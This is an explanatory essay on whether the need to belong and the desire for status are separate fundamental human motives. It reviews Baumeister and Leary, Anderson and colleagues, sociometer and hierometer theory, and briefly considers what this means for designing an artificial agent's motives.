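# The need to belong and the desire for status: one human motive or two?

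## What acceptance, status and a fundamental motive are

Psychologists use the need to belong and the desire for status to explain much of human social behaviour. The need to belong is a proposed drive to form and keep at least a minimum number of lasting, positive relationships. Baumeister and Leary (1995) argued for it at length in *The Need to Belong*, and more psychologists then took an interest in it. Status is the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person. Psychologists agree that people often want both acceptance and status, but disagree about whether the desire for status is a separate motive, a means to acceptance, or one product of a single drive underlying both. The answer also bears on whether an artificial agent modelled on the human brain could seek acceptance without seeking to rise above others.

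Nora and Felix work in the same office. Nora is everybody's friend. Colleagues save her a seat and miss her when she is away, but nobody asks her advice before a hard decision. Felix is a rival whom everybody admires. His colleagues copy his methods and rely on his judgement to settle their arguments, but they go to lunch without him. Nora has acceptance, which means that others like and include her (some studies call this inclusion). Felix has status. People who have one usually have the other, but not always. *Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders* (2016), a paper that compares two theories of self-esteem, notes that others can respect a person for competence without liking that person for warmth, or vice versa.

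### Two ways of being valuable

Nora and Felix are valuable to their colleagues in different ways. Leary and Gabriel (2022), in *The relentless pursuit of acceptance and belonging*, call what Nora has relational value, the degree to which other people value having a relationship with her. Felix has instrumental social value, which is how useful he seems to other people's goals. To tell the two apart, Leary and Gabriel ask whether others would value the relationship just as much if the person no longer had a useful resource such as expertise. Felix's colleagues would have little reason to keep consulting him if he lost his expertise, but Nora would still get the invitations if she forgot everything she knows about the business.

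On this account, acceptance depends on relational value and status depends on instrumental social value. But status can lead to acceptance, because people often come to value a relationship with someone who is useful to the group.

Leary has used the term "relational value" in a narrow and a broad sense. It comes from sociometer theory, which holds that self-esteem is a gauge of how accepted a person is. *Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders* recounts that the original 1995 version of the theory concerned acceptance in the sense of belonging to a community. A revision in 2000 widened this to the value that others place on a relationship for whatever reason, so that failing at something or being outperformed also counts as a threat to relational value. In this broad sense, relational value includes status, so the claim that people want status for the sake of relational value is true by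 definition, and no experiment could count against it. The claim is worth testing only in the narrow sense, in which Nora has a great deal of relational value and Felix has little.

### Status and its neighbours

*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015), a review that draws on psychology, sociology, economics and public health, describes the giving of status as an exchange. People defer to Felix because they want his help or want to learn from him, and their deference makes him more willing to help or teach them. To gain status, he must therefore seem good at things that matter to them and willing to use his ability for their benefit. Because status depends on how able someone seems, a confident person with no particular skill can gain it too. Status also varies from group to group, so Felix may have plenty of it in the office and none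 among his family.

Status exists in other people's opinions, so researchers often measure it by asking those people. Participants in *Be careful what you wish for*, for example, rated coworkers on three statements: that they respected the person, admired the person, and granted the person status.

Power, unlike status, is control over resources that others need, or the capacity to punish them. A supervisor who got the job through an uncle can have a great deal of power and no status, because subordinates do what the supervisor wants only as long as they have to. Dominance is a way of gaining influence through fear. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* adopts the contrast Henrich and Gil-White drew in 2001 between dominance and prestige, which is the influence people gain when others freely defer to their skill or knowledge. Prestige in this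 sense is very nearly what Anderson and colleagues mean by status. They left studies of dominance out of their review because, they said, few if any scholars have proposed a basic human need to intimidate people. That seems fair, but it means the review cannot show how much people want to be above others by whatever route is open to them.

Finally, socioeconomic position consists of income, education and occupation, most of which can be read from a bank statement and a résumé. It can bring status in a group that values money or schooling, but only to members who have more of these than the others do. Anderson and colleagues cite a university research group, studied in the 1950s, in which income was unrelated to status and status depended largely on technical skill.

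### Respect can be shared, rank cannot

Rank is a person's position above or below others. Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, define a hierarchy as a rank order along some dimension that people value, and a rank order requires at least one person or group to be below another. Rank is therefore scarce in a way that respect is not. Binning and Huo (2014), in *Understanding Status as a Social Resource*, point out that a school has only one valedictorian, the top pupil in the graduating class. A manager who has given away the only available promotion cannot offer it to anyone else, but a waitress who has treated one customer better than another can make up for it by being more attentive to the one she neglected, and nobody has to lose by it.

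People seem to act on this difference. In two studies that Binning and Huo describe, participants chose what to give others and what to withhold. They were much more willing to withhold wealth than dignified treatment, even from racists. The studies show what people think they owe one another, but not what they want for themselves.

Evidence that people want respect does not by itself show that they want to rank above others, because respect, unlike the top rank, is something everyone in a group can have. Anderson and colleagues, for example, count a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries as evidence for a status motive. Respondents reported whether they felt that others treated them with respect and whether they felt proud of something, and they could answer yes to both without outranking anyone.

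Rogers and Ashforth (2017), in *Respect in Organizations*, distinguish generalized respect, the sense that "we" are all valued here, from particularized respect, which the organization gives "me" for my own attributes and achievements. Generalized respect has no natural limit, but it is harder to judge whether particularized respect has one. Everyone may be able to have it if people excel at different things, since a group can admire one member's cooking and another's skill with numbers. However, when a group follows Felix's judgement on a decision, it is not following Nora's. Status as Anderson and colleagues define it includes this kind of deference, and they say that giving someone status puts that person in a higher position than one's own. Everyone can therefore enjoy part of what their definition covers at the same time, but perhaps not the deference.

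Respect, leadership and status are hard to separate in real groups. Anderson and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.84 between peers' ratings of respect and of status in one set of studies, and about 0.80 between ratings of leadership and of status in another (1 would be a perfect match). They therefore use respect and leadership as stand-ins for status, and they also include studies of formal rank in organizations and of income relative to one's neighbours. Using these stand-ins is reasonable for finding out who has status, but is a problem for finding out what people want, because people who have respect so often have rank too that one cannot easily tell which of the two attracted them.

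The field's inconsistent use of terms adds to the problem. *You have no power here!* defines social status as relative rank within a hierarchy, while Markus and Ridgeway (2022), in *The significance of status*, define it as inequality in esteem, honour and respect. Huo et al. (2010) note that researchers have used "respect" to mean a person's perceived standing in a group, the sense that the group likes the person, and fair treatment. *Understanding stigma consciousness* used a single question about how far American society dislikes, devalues or disrespects a given group, so the answers cannot separate acceptance from status. According to *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, almost no human brain-imaging study isolates freely given deference from rank in general. It is therefore useful to check what researchers asked or did before deciding whether a finding about "status" concerns the desire for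 status or for acceptance.

### Getting along and getting ahead

The personality psychologist Robert Hogan has older names for the two motives, "getting along" and "getting ahead". Hogan and Blickle (2017) argue in *Socioanalytic Theory* that people always live in groups and that every group has a status hierarchy. They infer that people have deep needs for acceptance and for status, and they add a need for predictability and meaning. They also think the needs for acceptance and status conflict, because others resent a person who succeeds, even while congratulating them, and a person who wants acceptance has to conform to what others expect, which makes high achievement difficult.

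Hogan and Blickle liken their contrast to David Bakan's 1966 distinction between communion, an individual's participation in something larger, and agency, the individual's effort to assert and advance itself. Later authors have kept the pairing. Huo and Binning (2008) based a model of respect on a need for status and a need to belong. Locke (2018) describes communal motives to fit in and agentic motives to stand out. Locke calls both fundamental, but cites the reviews by Baumeister and Leary and by Anderson and colleagues for this and adds no new evidence.

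The contrast does not prove that there are two motives. Agency covers mastery and self-protection as well as status, and Hogan's "getting ahead" includes power and control of resources. People can also differ along two dimensions without each person having two corresponding drives.

### What makes a motive fundamental

Most wants are not fundamental. A child's wish for ice cream comes from hunger, and satisfying it or refusing it has no effect on the child's life a year later. Theorists do not fully agree on where to draw the line, but Anderson and colleagues find four criteria that recur in earlier theories:

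- Satisfying the motive must affect long-term well-being and health. A passing good mood after a success is not enough, and people who go without must show lasting harm, such as chronic stress or illness.
- The motive must drive many kinds of behaviour in many settings. It should direct attention and thought as well as action, and gaining or losing its object should feel strongly pleasant or unpleasant.
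- It must not derive from another motive. People must want the thing for itself, as a reward in its own right.
- It must be universal, appearing across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities. People may still differ in how strongly they feel it and in how they pursue it: someone who wants status in a small hunting society does well to hunt better, and someone who wants it in a design firm does well to have ideas.

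They derive nine predictions about status from these four requirements. Most of the dispute is about the requirement that the motive not derive from another, because a want could meet the other three and still be a means to something else. If acceptance is vital to health and status reliably brings acceptance, people everywhere might pursue status in many ways, and suffer without it, while ultimately caring only about acceptance.

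People can also seek acceptance as a means to something else. Leary and Gabriel give the example of a businessperson who joins a trade association to make contacts and increase sales. This person seeks membership but does not care about the association or the people in it, and the need to belong may play no part. The same behaviour can serve a desire for acceptance, a desire for status, or neither, so watching people pursue acceptance or status is not enough to show why they do it.

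Anderson and colleagues therefore turn to statistics. They reason that if status matters in its own right, it should predict well-being even after controlling for acceptance, that is, among people who feel equally accepted. This is a sensible test, but the criterion is about what causes a want, not what predicts an outcome. How far the test can show that the criterion is met depends on what it means to call the two wants separable.

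### Three meanings of "separable"

Acceptance and status can be *measured apart* if people's scores on the two differ and each predicts something the other does not. Anderson and colleagues cite studies in which people's reports of their own status predicted their well-being even after the researchers controlled for how accepted, included and liked people felt in their groups.

Acceptance and status can be *changed separately* if an event can change one without changing the other. In an experiment from the same set of studies, participants imagined meeting someone who had either very high or very low standing in the groups that mattered to them. The exercise changed how much status participants felt they had but had no effect on how accepted they felt. Those made to feel higher in status then reported greater well-being than those made to feel lower.

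The two wants can be *built apart* if the mechanism for one can exist without the mechanism for the other. A mechanism here is whatever in a brain or a machine makes an outcome worth pursuing. Only this criterion answers the question about an artificial agent. Suppose a single mechanism made any sign of another person's good opinion rewarding. Warmth and admiration would still be different opinions, so researchers could distinguish them with a questionnaire, or give people one without the other in an experiment. But removing the mechanism would remove both wants, and copying it into a machine would presumably produce both.

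Measurements and experiments are still evidence. If nobody could tell feeling accepted from feeling respected, or if every change in one also changed the other, there would be little reason to look for two mechanisms. It also matters which motive can occur without the other. Evidence that some people seek status but don't care about company is of little use to an engineer who wants an agent that seeks acceptance but not status.

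It is unclear how many mechanisms acceptance involves. Leary and Gabriel discuss a proposal that people have at least five, one each for communities, working coalitions, mates, kin and friends, because each kind of relationship has its own criteria for acceptance and would have affected survival and reproduction in its own way. But they note that rejection produces much the same emotions whoever does the rejecting, and that one relationship can partly replace another, as when soldiers far from home become a kind of family to one another. They take this partial substitution as a sign of some general underlying motive. One could look for the same sign between acceptance and status by asking whether being admired helps a person who is socially excluded.

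## The view that belonging is basic and status is sought for its sake

Some theorists have suggested that people want status only because it helps them belong. This view assumes that people have a need to belong, which Baumeister and Leary argued for in 1995 by reviewing about three decades of research.

### What it takes to belong

Baumeister and Leary propose that the need to belong has two parts. People need frequent contact with the same few others, ideally pleasant and at least mostly free of conflict. They also need to see this contact as part of a bond that will last and in which each person cares about the other's welfare. Baumeister and Leary are less sure that the caring has to be mutual, and think it may be enough to believe that the other person cares.

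If people need both a lasting bond and frequent contact, having only one should leave them partly satisfied. Gerstel and Gross, who studied married couples living apart for work in the 1980s, found that the couples valued the marriage but missed small talk. Telephone calls did not make up for it, though regular weekend visits made the separation less stressful. There is much less evidence about people who have contact without a bond. Baumeister and Leary rely on studies of prostitutes, some of whom tried to cultivate regular clients even where brief encounters would have paid better. They concede that this research was not rigorous.

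Felix's colleagues consult him every day, but under the second requirement he does not belong unless he believes that they care what happens to him. On this definition, status is therefore not a kind of belonging but at most a way to gain it.

### The evidence for a need to belong

If people need bonds, they should form them easily. In the Robbers Cave study, Muzafer Sherif and colleagues randomly divided boys who did not know one another into two groups. The boys quickly became loyal to their own group, and more so once they discovered a rival group. When the researchers later merged the two groups and gave them shared goals, the boys' loyalties largely shifted to the new group, although the old antagonism slowed the shift.

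Henri Tajfel and colleagues produced favouritism merely by sorting people into categories on a seemingly arbitrary basis. Participants gave larger rewards to members of their own category than to others. A later team got the same result with groups drawn by lottery. Baumeister and Leary take this as a sign that people bond readily. But participants who favoured their own group may also have wanted it to rank above the other, so the finding does not clearly support belonging over status as the motive.

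If belonging is a basic need, people should also resist breaking bonds. Baumeister and Leary describe encounter groups and training groups, which meet for a set period and then disband. Members know this from the start, and the group may have served its purpose, yet they promise to stay in touch and plan reunions, few of which take place. Because these relationships have little further practical use, they are better evidence than marriages, which people may keep up for money or children. All of this research is observational, since researchers cannot ethically break up people's relationships.

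If belonging is a need and not just a want, going without bonds should do lasting harm. Goodwin and colleagues (1987) found that married people survived cancer better than single people, even after controlling for how early the cancer was diagnosed, how likely the patient was to get treatment, and smoking. Lowenthal and Haven (1968) found that widows who had someone to confide in were only slightly more depressed than married women, while widows without a confidant were much more depressed. Both findings are correlational. A spouse may help a patient in practical ways that have nothing to do with belonging, and people may avoid those who are already ill or unhappy. Baumeister and Leary acknowledge these problems, but report that the studies able to establish the direction of cause consistently found that a lack of belonging came first and led to the harm.

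Finally, if people need a minimum number of bonds, those who have enough should lose interest in more (satiation), and one bond should be able to partly replace another (substitution). Linda Beckman (1981) found that older childless widows were happier when they had more and better contact with other people. Among older women with children, the amount of other contact made no difference to happiness. Beckman's explanation was that most mothers already had a minimum of company from their children. But substitution has limits. A 1986 review concluded that good friendships do not offset the harm of a bad marriage.

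The experimental evidence on satiation is about praise and admiration, which are at least as close to status as to belonging. Gewirtz and Baer (1958) found that praise improved children's performance on a task, and improved it more if the children had just spent a short time alone. If an adult had first interviewed the children and admired whatever they said about themselves, further praise had no effect. Baumeister and Leary cite this as support, while noting that the experiment involved no lasting relationships.

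These findings are strong evidence that people want lasting relationships and suffer without them, but much weaker evidence that this want is more basic than others. Baumeister and Leary also require that a fundamental motive not derive from another, and they call the claim that belonging meets this requirement probably the least well supported part of their theory. They had found no clear evidence that the need to belong derives from another motive, but they had no good way to show that it doesn't. Explaining the desire for status by the need to belong therefore relies on a working assumption that the need to belong does not itself derive from another motive.

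### Self-esteem as a gauge of acceptance

Leary and colleagues also proposed a way people might keep track of how well they belong. In their account, sociometer theory, self-esteem is part of an evolved system that regulates social inclusion. *Is Self-Regard a Sociometer or a Hierometer?* (Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides, 2018) tests this theory against a rival in which self-esteem tracks status.

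Suppose Nora's colleagues stop saving her a seat at lunch. The system works in three steps:

1. Nora picks up a cue that the others may value her company less than they did.
2. Her self-esteem drops, which is unpleasant and draws her attention to the problem.
3. She tries to repair the relationship, perhaps by apologising for something or doing someone a favour, and keeps trying until she feels accepted enough.

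On this view, self-esteem works like a fuel gauge. A driver who watches the needle wants petrol, and pushing the needle up would not fill the tank. In the same way, people who seem to want self-esteem for itself want the acceptance it measures. The view explains the desire for status similarly, as coming from the need to belong.

The third step is the least reliable. Leary and Gabriel report that people who feel rejected sometimes try harder to be accepted, but may also lash out at those who rejected them or withdraw from other people, and neither response does much to restore a relationship. The second step may also not be the only cause of distress. Mathes, Adams and Davies (1985) expected that losing a partner to a rival would make people anxious by threatening their self-esteem, but found that losing the relationship led to anxiety directly.

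If a new colleague gives better advice than Felix does, Felix may think less of himself even though his place in the office hasn't changed. The original version of the theory could not easily explain this unless Felix also feared exclusion. The revised version can, because it says that self-esteem tracks relational value in the broad sense, and Felix's advice is now worth less to his colleagues. But relational value in that sense already includes status, so his lower self-esteem is not evidence that he wants status for the sake of belonging.

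### The argument from belonging to status

The case for deriving status from belonging has four steps:

1. Early humans could not survive alone. They relied on a group to share food, help care for children and defend them against rivals.
2. People who wanted acceptance therefore left more descendants, and the desire for acceptance became part of human nature.
3. Groups are readier to accept and keep people who are useful to them.
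4. People who want acceptance therefore try to show that they are able and willing to help, and this is how one earns status.

If this view is right, Felix works at being the office expert so that his colleagues will keep him in the group, and he would care much less about their admiration if he were sure that he belonged.

Baumeister and Leary made suggestions of this kind in 1995, though they wrote more about power, achievement and fame than about respect. They thought that the need for power may well come from the need to belong, and that people prefer achievements that others recognise to solitary ones because achievement is partly about other people. They also cited a history of fame by Leo Braudy, who traced the desire for fame to a dream of being accepted for ever after. Leary and Gabriel supply more of the third and fourth steps. They point out that people get into a working team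 because they can contribute to its goals, and they count achievement and gathering resources that others need among the main ways people pursue acceptance.

Some findings fit the argument well, and Leary, Katrina Jongman-Sereno and Kate Diebels discuss several in a chapter on the pursuit of status in *The Psychology of Social Status*, edited by Cheng, Tracy and Anderson (2014). In research by Okimoto and Wrzesniewski (2012), people who felt marginal in their group were less willing to volunteer for its benefit if the group would not find out. One would expect this of people who are unsure of their place and trying to look worth keeping. But marginal members probably lack respect as well as acceptance, and the same behaviour would also make sense if they wanted respect.

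In another study that Leary, Jongman-Sereno and Diebels cite, more than 65 per cent of participants did not want the highest rank in their group. Someone who seeks status only to stay in the group does not need to come first, and may do better not to, because trying to get ahead can make the others like them less. But there are other explanations: high status brings more work and responsibility, and people turn down a high ranking when they expect the others to learn that they performed badly.

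### Where the argument falls short

The four steps explain why a desire for status could have evolved, but they do not show that people today want status as a means to acceptance. The taste for sweet things presumably evolved because sugar supplies energy, yet someone who has just eaten a large dinner may still want dessert, and not for the energy. If useful people were more likely to keep their place in the group, natural selection could have given people a desire for acceptance and enough intelligence to see that being useful helps. Or it could have made respect rewarding in itself, so that people would pursue it even when they were not worried about their place. In the second case, the desire for status evolved because status helped people belong, but it is now a separate desire. The four steps do not favour either possibility.

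The view also explains why people want to be useful better than it explains why they want to outrank others. A group can keep everyone who contributes, so someone who wants only to be kept needs to be useful enough and gains nothing more from being the most useful. If the group has room for only a few, however, members have to be more useful than their competitors. Outside such cases, the view does not easily explain why some people keep trying to outrank others once their place is safe.

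The same difficulty comes up in a 1962 essay by the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, which Baumeister and Leary use to support their view. Morgenthau argued that people pursue power, like love, to escape loneliness. He also observed that power often fails to relieve it, so that the most powerful people end up isolated and demand that their subjects love them. Baumeister and Leary conclude that the need to belong may be a major source of the desire for power. But if people pursue power in order to belong, and it often leaves them isolated, one has to explain why they keep pursuing it. They may be mistaken about what will make them less lonely, or they may want power for some other reason.

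### What Leary and Sheldon claim

Anderson and colleagues name two works whose authors deny that the desire for status is fundamental: the 2014 chapter by Leary, Jongman-Sereno and Diebels, and a 2011 paper by the psychologist Kennon Sheldon. Neither work is mainly about whether status derives from belonging, though both are easy to read as claiming that it does.

Much of the chapter is about how status and acceptance differ. Leary and his co-authors trace status to instrumental social value and acceptance to relational value, and add that people valued for their usefulness are easier to replace. If Felix left, his colleagues could turn to anyone with the same expertise, but another friendly person would not make up for losing Nora. Following the sociologist Peter Blau, Leary and his co-authors describe status and acceptance as the two main routes to social integration, by which they mean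 being included in other people's activities and groups.

They do call acceptance "arguably the more important" because a friend's affection carries over across settings and brings companionship and care, while status usually holds only in a particular context. They expect a well-liked person of low status to fare better in life than a respected person whom nobody likes. This claim concerns which does people more good and leaves open where the desires come from. Even if sleep matters more to a person's health than company does, it doesn't follow that people want company in order to sleep.

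The idea of two routes to integration comes closer to a derivation, because status and acceptance both lead to integration. If people want integration, they might want status as one way of getting it. But integration in Blau's sense requires less than belonging does. Felix's colleagues include him in every important meeting but have no lasting concern for his welfare. On this reading, status and acceptance would each be a means to inclusion, which is different from status being a means to acceptance.

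Sheldon (2011) distinguishes two things that psychologists mean by a need: a motive that drives behaviour, and an experience that people require to thrive. Status would be a need only in the first sense if people chased it all their lives and were no better for having it. But that would not show that they chase it for the sake of belonging.

Self-determination theory, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, is a theory of needs in Sheldon's second sense. Its three needs are autonomy (the sense that one's actions are one's own), competence (the sense of being effective) and relatedness (the sense of being close to others). Status is not on the list. Competence overlaps with it a little, since people often respect those who are good at things, but a person can feel competent at a task that nobody else knows about. The list is evidence that some leading theorists do not regard status as a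 basic need, but not that they trace it to relatedness.

### Ten candidate needs compared

Sheldon had earlier tested this list with Andrew Elliot, Youngmee Kim and Tim Kasser. In *What Is Satisfying About Satisfying Events?* (2001), they asked students to describe the most satisfying event they had experienced in a given period, then rate how far it had involved each of ten candidate needs. These included autonomy, competence, relatedness, self-esteem, security, money and luxury, and "popularity-influence". The three studies used samples from the United States and South Korea, and the last also asked about unsatisfying events.

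Relatedness was consistently among the top four needs, along with autonomy, competence and self-esteem. This was true both of how strongly the needs featured in the events and of how closely they were associated with good feelings about those events. Popularity-influence and money and luxury were among the less important candidates. People's best moments seem to have much more to do with being close to others than with standing above them.

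Anderson and colleagues answer evidence of this kind by distinguishing status from money, power and good looks. They accept that those three do not strongly predict how satisfied people are with their lives. But a person can be rich, powerful or beautiful without anyone's respect, so a weak result for one of them is little evidence against a desire for respect.

The reply only partly succeeds against the 2001 study. The complaint about money does not apply, because Sheldon and his co-authors put money and luxury in a separate category, and popularity-influence does not measure looks. The complaint about power is stronger, because people can influence others by controlling what they need. Popularity may also mean being widely liked, which is closer to acceptance. No candidate need on the list is simply the respect and admiration of others. Still, when colleagues follow Felix's advice because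 they trust his judgement, he has a kind of influence that is central to status. If people enjoyed that kind of influence most, popularity-influence should probably have scored higher than it did.

The high ranking of self-esteem also makes the ratings harder to interpret. People may feel good about themselves after an event because others admired them for it, in which case the self-esteem ratings would include some of the satisfaction that comes from status. Sociometer theorists would attribute the good feeling to acceptance instead, and the ratings alone cannot show which explanation is right.

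A ranking of satisfying events can also show only so much about where a motive comes from. Students who eat regularly are unlikely to name a meal as the high point of their month, but hunger is still a basic motive. The low ranking of popularity-influence suggests that it contributes less than relatedness to the events people remember as most satisfying. To show that people want status for the sake of belonging, we would need evidence that the desire for status weakens when belonging is secure, or that status does people no good unless it brings acceptance.

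## The view that the desire for status is a motive of its own

In their 2015 review, Anderson and colleagues defend the "status hypothesis" that people everywhere want status as an end in itself, whether or not it helps them belong.

Even before looking at the evidence, there are two reasons to expect the desire for status to be a motive of its own. The first is evolutionary. Many social animals seek high status, and it probably helped early humans survive and reproduce. The second is that every human group has differences in status, and people at the top get more attention, more influence over decisions and easier access to scarce resources, so everyone has reason to pursue it. But the second reason fits poorly with the conclusion. If people pursue status because it brings influence and resources, their desire for it comes from the desire for those things, even if it has nothing to do with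 belonging.

### The nine predictions and the evidence for them

Each of the four requirements for a fundamental motive yields at least one of the review's nine predictions:

- Well-being: people with higher status should be happier (prediction 1), have higher self-esteem (2) and have less mental and physical illness (3).
- Behaviour: people should pay close attention to status (4), work to gain and keep it (5), prefer groups, relationships and organizations that give them more of it (6) and react strongly when they might lose it (7).
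- Independence from other motives: the effects of having or wanting status should remain after controlling for belonging (8).
- Universality: the desire for status should appear across differences in culture, gender, age and personality (9).

The review draws its evidence from seven kinds of study. Some use peers' ratings of a person's status, and some use the person's own rating, which is about as accurate as any one peer's. Others measure respect, leadership, deferential behaviour, formal rank, or income and education relative to the people nearby. The review excludes studies of dominance, studies of power, and studies of children in which "status" means the number of classmates who like the child.

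Anderson and colleagues find support for all nine predictions, though some of it is weaker than the rest. People notice small signs of status. Carolyn and Muzafer Sherif described a company whose vice presidents all started with a one-pen desk set. One got a two-pen set, and within four days every vice president had a three-pen set. Mast and Hall (2004) cut pairs of coworkers out of candid photographs and pasted them on a white background, and observers could still judge very well who ranked higher. The photographs are weak evidence of a desire for status, since anyone who wants to keep a job needs to know who gives the orders. The desk sets are better evidence, because a third pen has little use except to impress people.

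People also react strongly when they might lose status. Wilson and Daly (1985) studied killings in Detroit and concluded that threats to status were the most common trigger of deadly conflicts between men. Many of these conflicts began with something as minor as an argument over a pool table. Dickerson and Kemeny (2004) combined 208 studies of stress and found that levels of the hormone cortisol rose more than three times as much when other people could judge a participant's performance as when nobody could.

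A sociometer theorist would say that the participants feared rejection. Anderson and colleagues reply that most of the studies used public tests of competence, such as mental arithmetic in front of an audience. Looking incompetent lowers a person's status, but people sometimes like someone who seems less competent more than someone who seems highly competent. This is a fair point about friends and colleagues, who know a person in other ways, but strangers have little except the arithmetic to judge a participant by, so failing in front of them might also feel like rejection.

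Generosity is even harder to interpret. In laboratory games, participants give more to a shared fund when others can see their contributions, and groups grant more respect to members who give more. Anderson and colleagues interpret this as the pursuit of status, but a person who wanted only to be liked would have the same reason to be generous in public. To tell the two desires apart, researchers need to study behaviour that earns respect but not affection.

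### Two arguments against derivation

Anderson and colleagues give two arguments that the desire for status does not come from the need to belong. One is that status still predicted well-being, self-esteem and depression in the studies that controlled for acceptance.

The other argument is that people seem to pursue status even when doing so makes them less likely to be accepted, which they should not do if they want status only for the sake of acceptance. Anderson and colleagues cite boasting, refusing to ask for help, trying not to look conformist, and overconfidence as examples.

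Defenders of the belonging view can reply that nobody seeks acceptance from everyone at once. A pupil who is rude to a teacher may lose the teacher's goodwill but gain the affection of the class. So for each behaviour that puts someone off, one should ask whether people might do it to win acceptance from someone else.

### Self-promotion

Godfrey, Jones and Lord (1986) asked some participants in a laboratory conversation to make their partner like them. These participants agreed with the partner's ideas, nodded and smiled more, and paid more compliments. Those trying to look competent avoided paying compliments, and people who promoted themselves were no better liked for it. Participants in Powers and Zuroff (1988) rated a self-promoting actor as more competent but less socially attractive. The thesis *The Relationship Between Self-Monitoring and Successful Ingratiation* summarises earlier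 research as showing that presenting one's abilities and achievements tends to reduce liking, while presenting good interpersonal qualities tends to increase it.

These findings show that charm and boasting have different effects, and that people know how to be charming when they want someone to like them. They do not show why people boast in ordinary life. Godfrey and colleagues told participants what to aim for, so their experiment cannot show what participants would have aimed for otherwise.

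A boaster might also want acceptance from a particular audience. Leary and Gabriel point out that working teams choose members who can contribute, so a newcomer who wants a place on Felix's team has good reason to list her achievements, even if the colleague sitting next to her finds it tiresome. She may also misjudge the effect and expect people to like her for it. People often choose poor ways to win affection, and self-promotion is one of them. Anderson and colleagues report that peers' ratings of a person's competence correlate at about 0.72 with status but only about 0.23 with liking.

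Boasting also does not have to make a person less liked. *Dual-promotion* (2023) notes that researchers have tended to treat self-promotion as a trade-off in which a person seems more competent but less warm. The paper proposes that people combine claims about their own work with compliments or credit to others. If this works, someone who wants both respect and affection can promote themselves without sacrificing either, so self-promotion alone is weak evidence of which they want more.

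### Refusing to ask for help

Jecker and Landy found in 1969 that asking for help can make people like the person who asks. But asking also gives the helper status, because it shows that the asker needs the helper's expertise. Someone who cares about status should therefore be more hesitant to ask than someone who cares about acceptance.

Flynn and colleagues (2006) studied MBA students. High self-monitors, who adjust their behaviour closely to the impression it makes, more often said that they wanted their peers' respect and esteem. They sought help from fewer classmates than other students did but gave more help, and their classmates granted them higher status. This combination fits a desire for status well. If these students had wanted only affection, it is unclear why they would have been so willing to give help and so reluctant to receive it. A difference in audience does not easily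 explain this either, because they could have asked the same classmates they helped. But people who fear rejection may also avoid asking for help, since the other person might refuse or find them a burden.

Ryan, Hicks and Midgley (1997) found that schoolchildren who gave priority to social status were more likely to say they did not ask questions in class, even when they did not understand the lesson. Anderson and colleagues quote one of the statements used to measure this priority: "It is important to me to belong to the popular group at school." A child could agree with that out of a desire for status or for acceptance, and the word "belong" suggests acceptance at least as much as status. A pupil who stays silent may well be seeking acceptance from classmates who laugh at anyone who needs help.

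### Avoiding the look of conformity

People tend to like others who resemble them, so a need to belong should make them conform. Yet people often try to hide that someone else has influenced them. In an experiment by Braver and colleagues (1977), participants yielded less to a persuasive speech when a third person was watching than when they were alone. Anderson and colleagues infer that the participants wanted to look resolute.

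This experiment includes the second audience, the observer. The participants may have wanted the observer's respect, or they may have thought the observer would like them better if they had minds of their own. The experiment does not distinguish these motives, because it varied who was present rather than what the participants wanted. Some groups also make independence a condition of acceptance. Art students, for example, may lose interest in a classmate who paints exactly as they do.

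The review's other example is less convincing. Nolan and colleagues (2008) found that Californians were unlikely to name their neighbours' behaviour as a reason for saving energy, although it had a stronger effect than any other factor studied. Anderson and colleagues describe these residents as hesitant to admit the influence. But the original article is titled *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, which suggests that the residents had not noticed it.

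### Overconfidence

The evidence on overconfidence is better, because researchers measured what people wanted instead of inferring it from what they did. *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion and colleagues, 2012) reports six studies. In the first three, people who overestimated their ability gained higher status in their groups. The fourth found that overconfident people behave in ways that make them look competent. The last two tested whether a desire for status makes people overconfident.

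According to the 2015 review, people's desire for status predicted how overconfident they were, and their need to belong did not. In an experiment, some participants imagined starting a job where they could move up the company hierarchy, while a control group imagined losing a concert ticket and then finding it. Those who imagined the job rated themselves more highly on skills that would earn respect at work, such as critical thinking, but not on athletic or artistic skills.

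A desire for acceptance from a different audience is a weaker explanation here. If overconfident people were trying to win acceptance from anyone, their need to belong should have predicted their overconfidence, but it did not. That might be because the measure mostly reflected how much people want friends, not how much they want acceptance from a working team. The experiment has a different problem, because a promotion also brings money and power, and imagining the job may have made participants want those as well as respect.

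In *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (2026), Mayiwar, Løhre and colleagues repeated and extended the fifth of the six studies and again found that people with a stronger desire for status tended to be more overconfident. This strengthens the case that wanting status leads people to overrate themselves, although the association alone cannot rule out that confident people come to want more status.

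Another way to test whether the desire for status derives from the need to belong is to look for people who want status but have little interest in acceptance. If people want status only in order to belong, those who do not care about belonging should not care about status either. *Climbing the Dark Ladder* measures the two desires separately in relation to the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, traits that go with callous and self-centred behaviour. It tests whether each trait is linked to the desire for status after controlling for the desire for inclusion, and to the desire for inclusion after controlling for the desire for status.

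A desire for acceptance could explain all four kinds of behaviour, but only by supposing a different audience each time, such as a team that wants skilled members, classmates who laugh at questions, or a group that prizes independence. A desire for respect explains all four without changing the explanation. If defenders of the belonging view can always suppose another audience, no behaviour could count against their view. They would need to say in advance whose acceptance a person wants, and then show that the person stops seeking status once that audience has accepted them.

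Even if that test failed, it would not show that people want status for itself. A fundamental motive must not derive from *any* other motive, and prediction 8 compares status only with belonging. People may work hard because they enjoy achieving things, and gain respect as a by-product. It is hard to tell from the outside which motive someone has. In one experiment in *Be careful what you wish for*, participants read about a hard-working person who wanted either status or achievement. The researchers expected them to grant the person who wanted status less of it for the same work. According to the paper's subtitle, others give less status to people they perceive to desire it. People who want status therefore have good reason to say that they want to achieve something, and questionnaires may underestimate how many people want status.

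### Hierometer theory

If the desire for status is a separate motive, people might also have a separate way of tracking their status. Hierometer theory, which *Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders* introduced in 2016, proposes that self-esteem and narcissism both track it. Narcissism here means a personality trait that everyone has to some degree, not a disorder. It includes an interest in leadership, a liking for showing off and a sense of entitlement. The paper calls self-esteem and narcissism together "self-regard".

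According to the theory, a person's self-regard rises and falls with their status, and in turn affects how assertively they behave. Suppose someone challenges Felix's plan in a meeting. If his colleagues have been taking his advice for months, he feels sure of himself and defends the plan. If they have recently begun to ignore him, he feels less sure and lets the matter drop.

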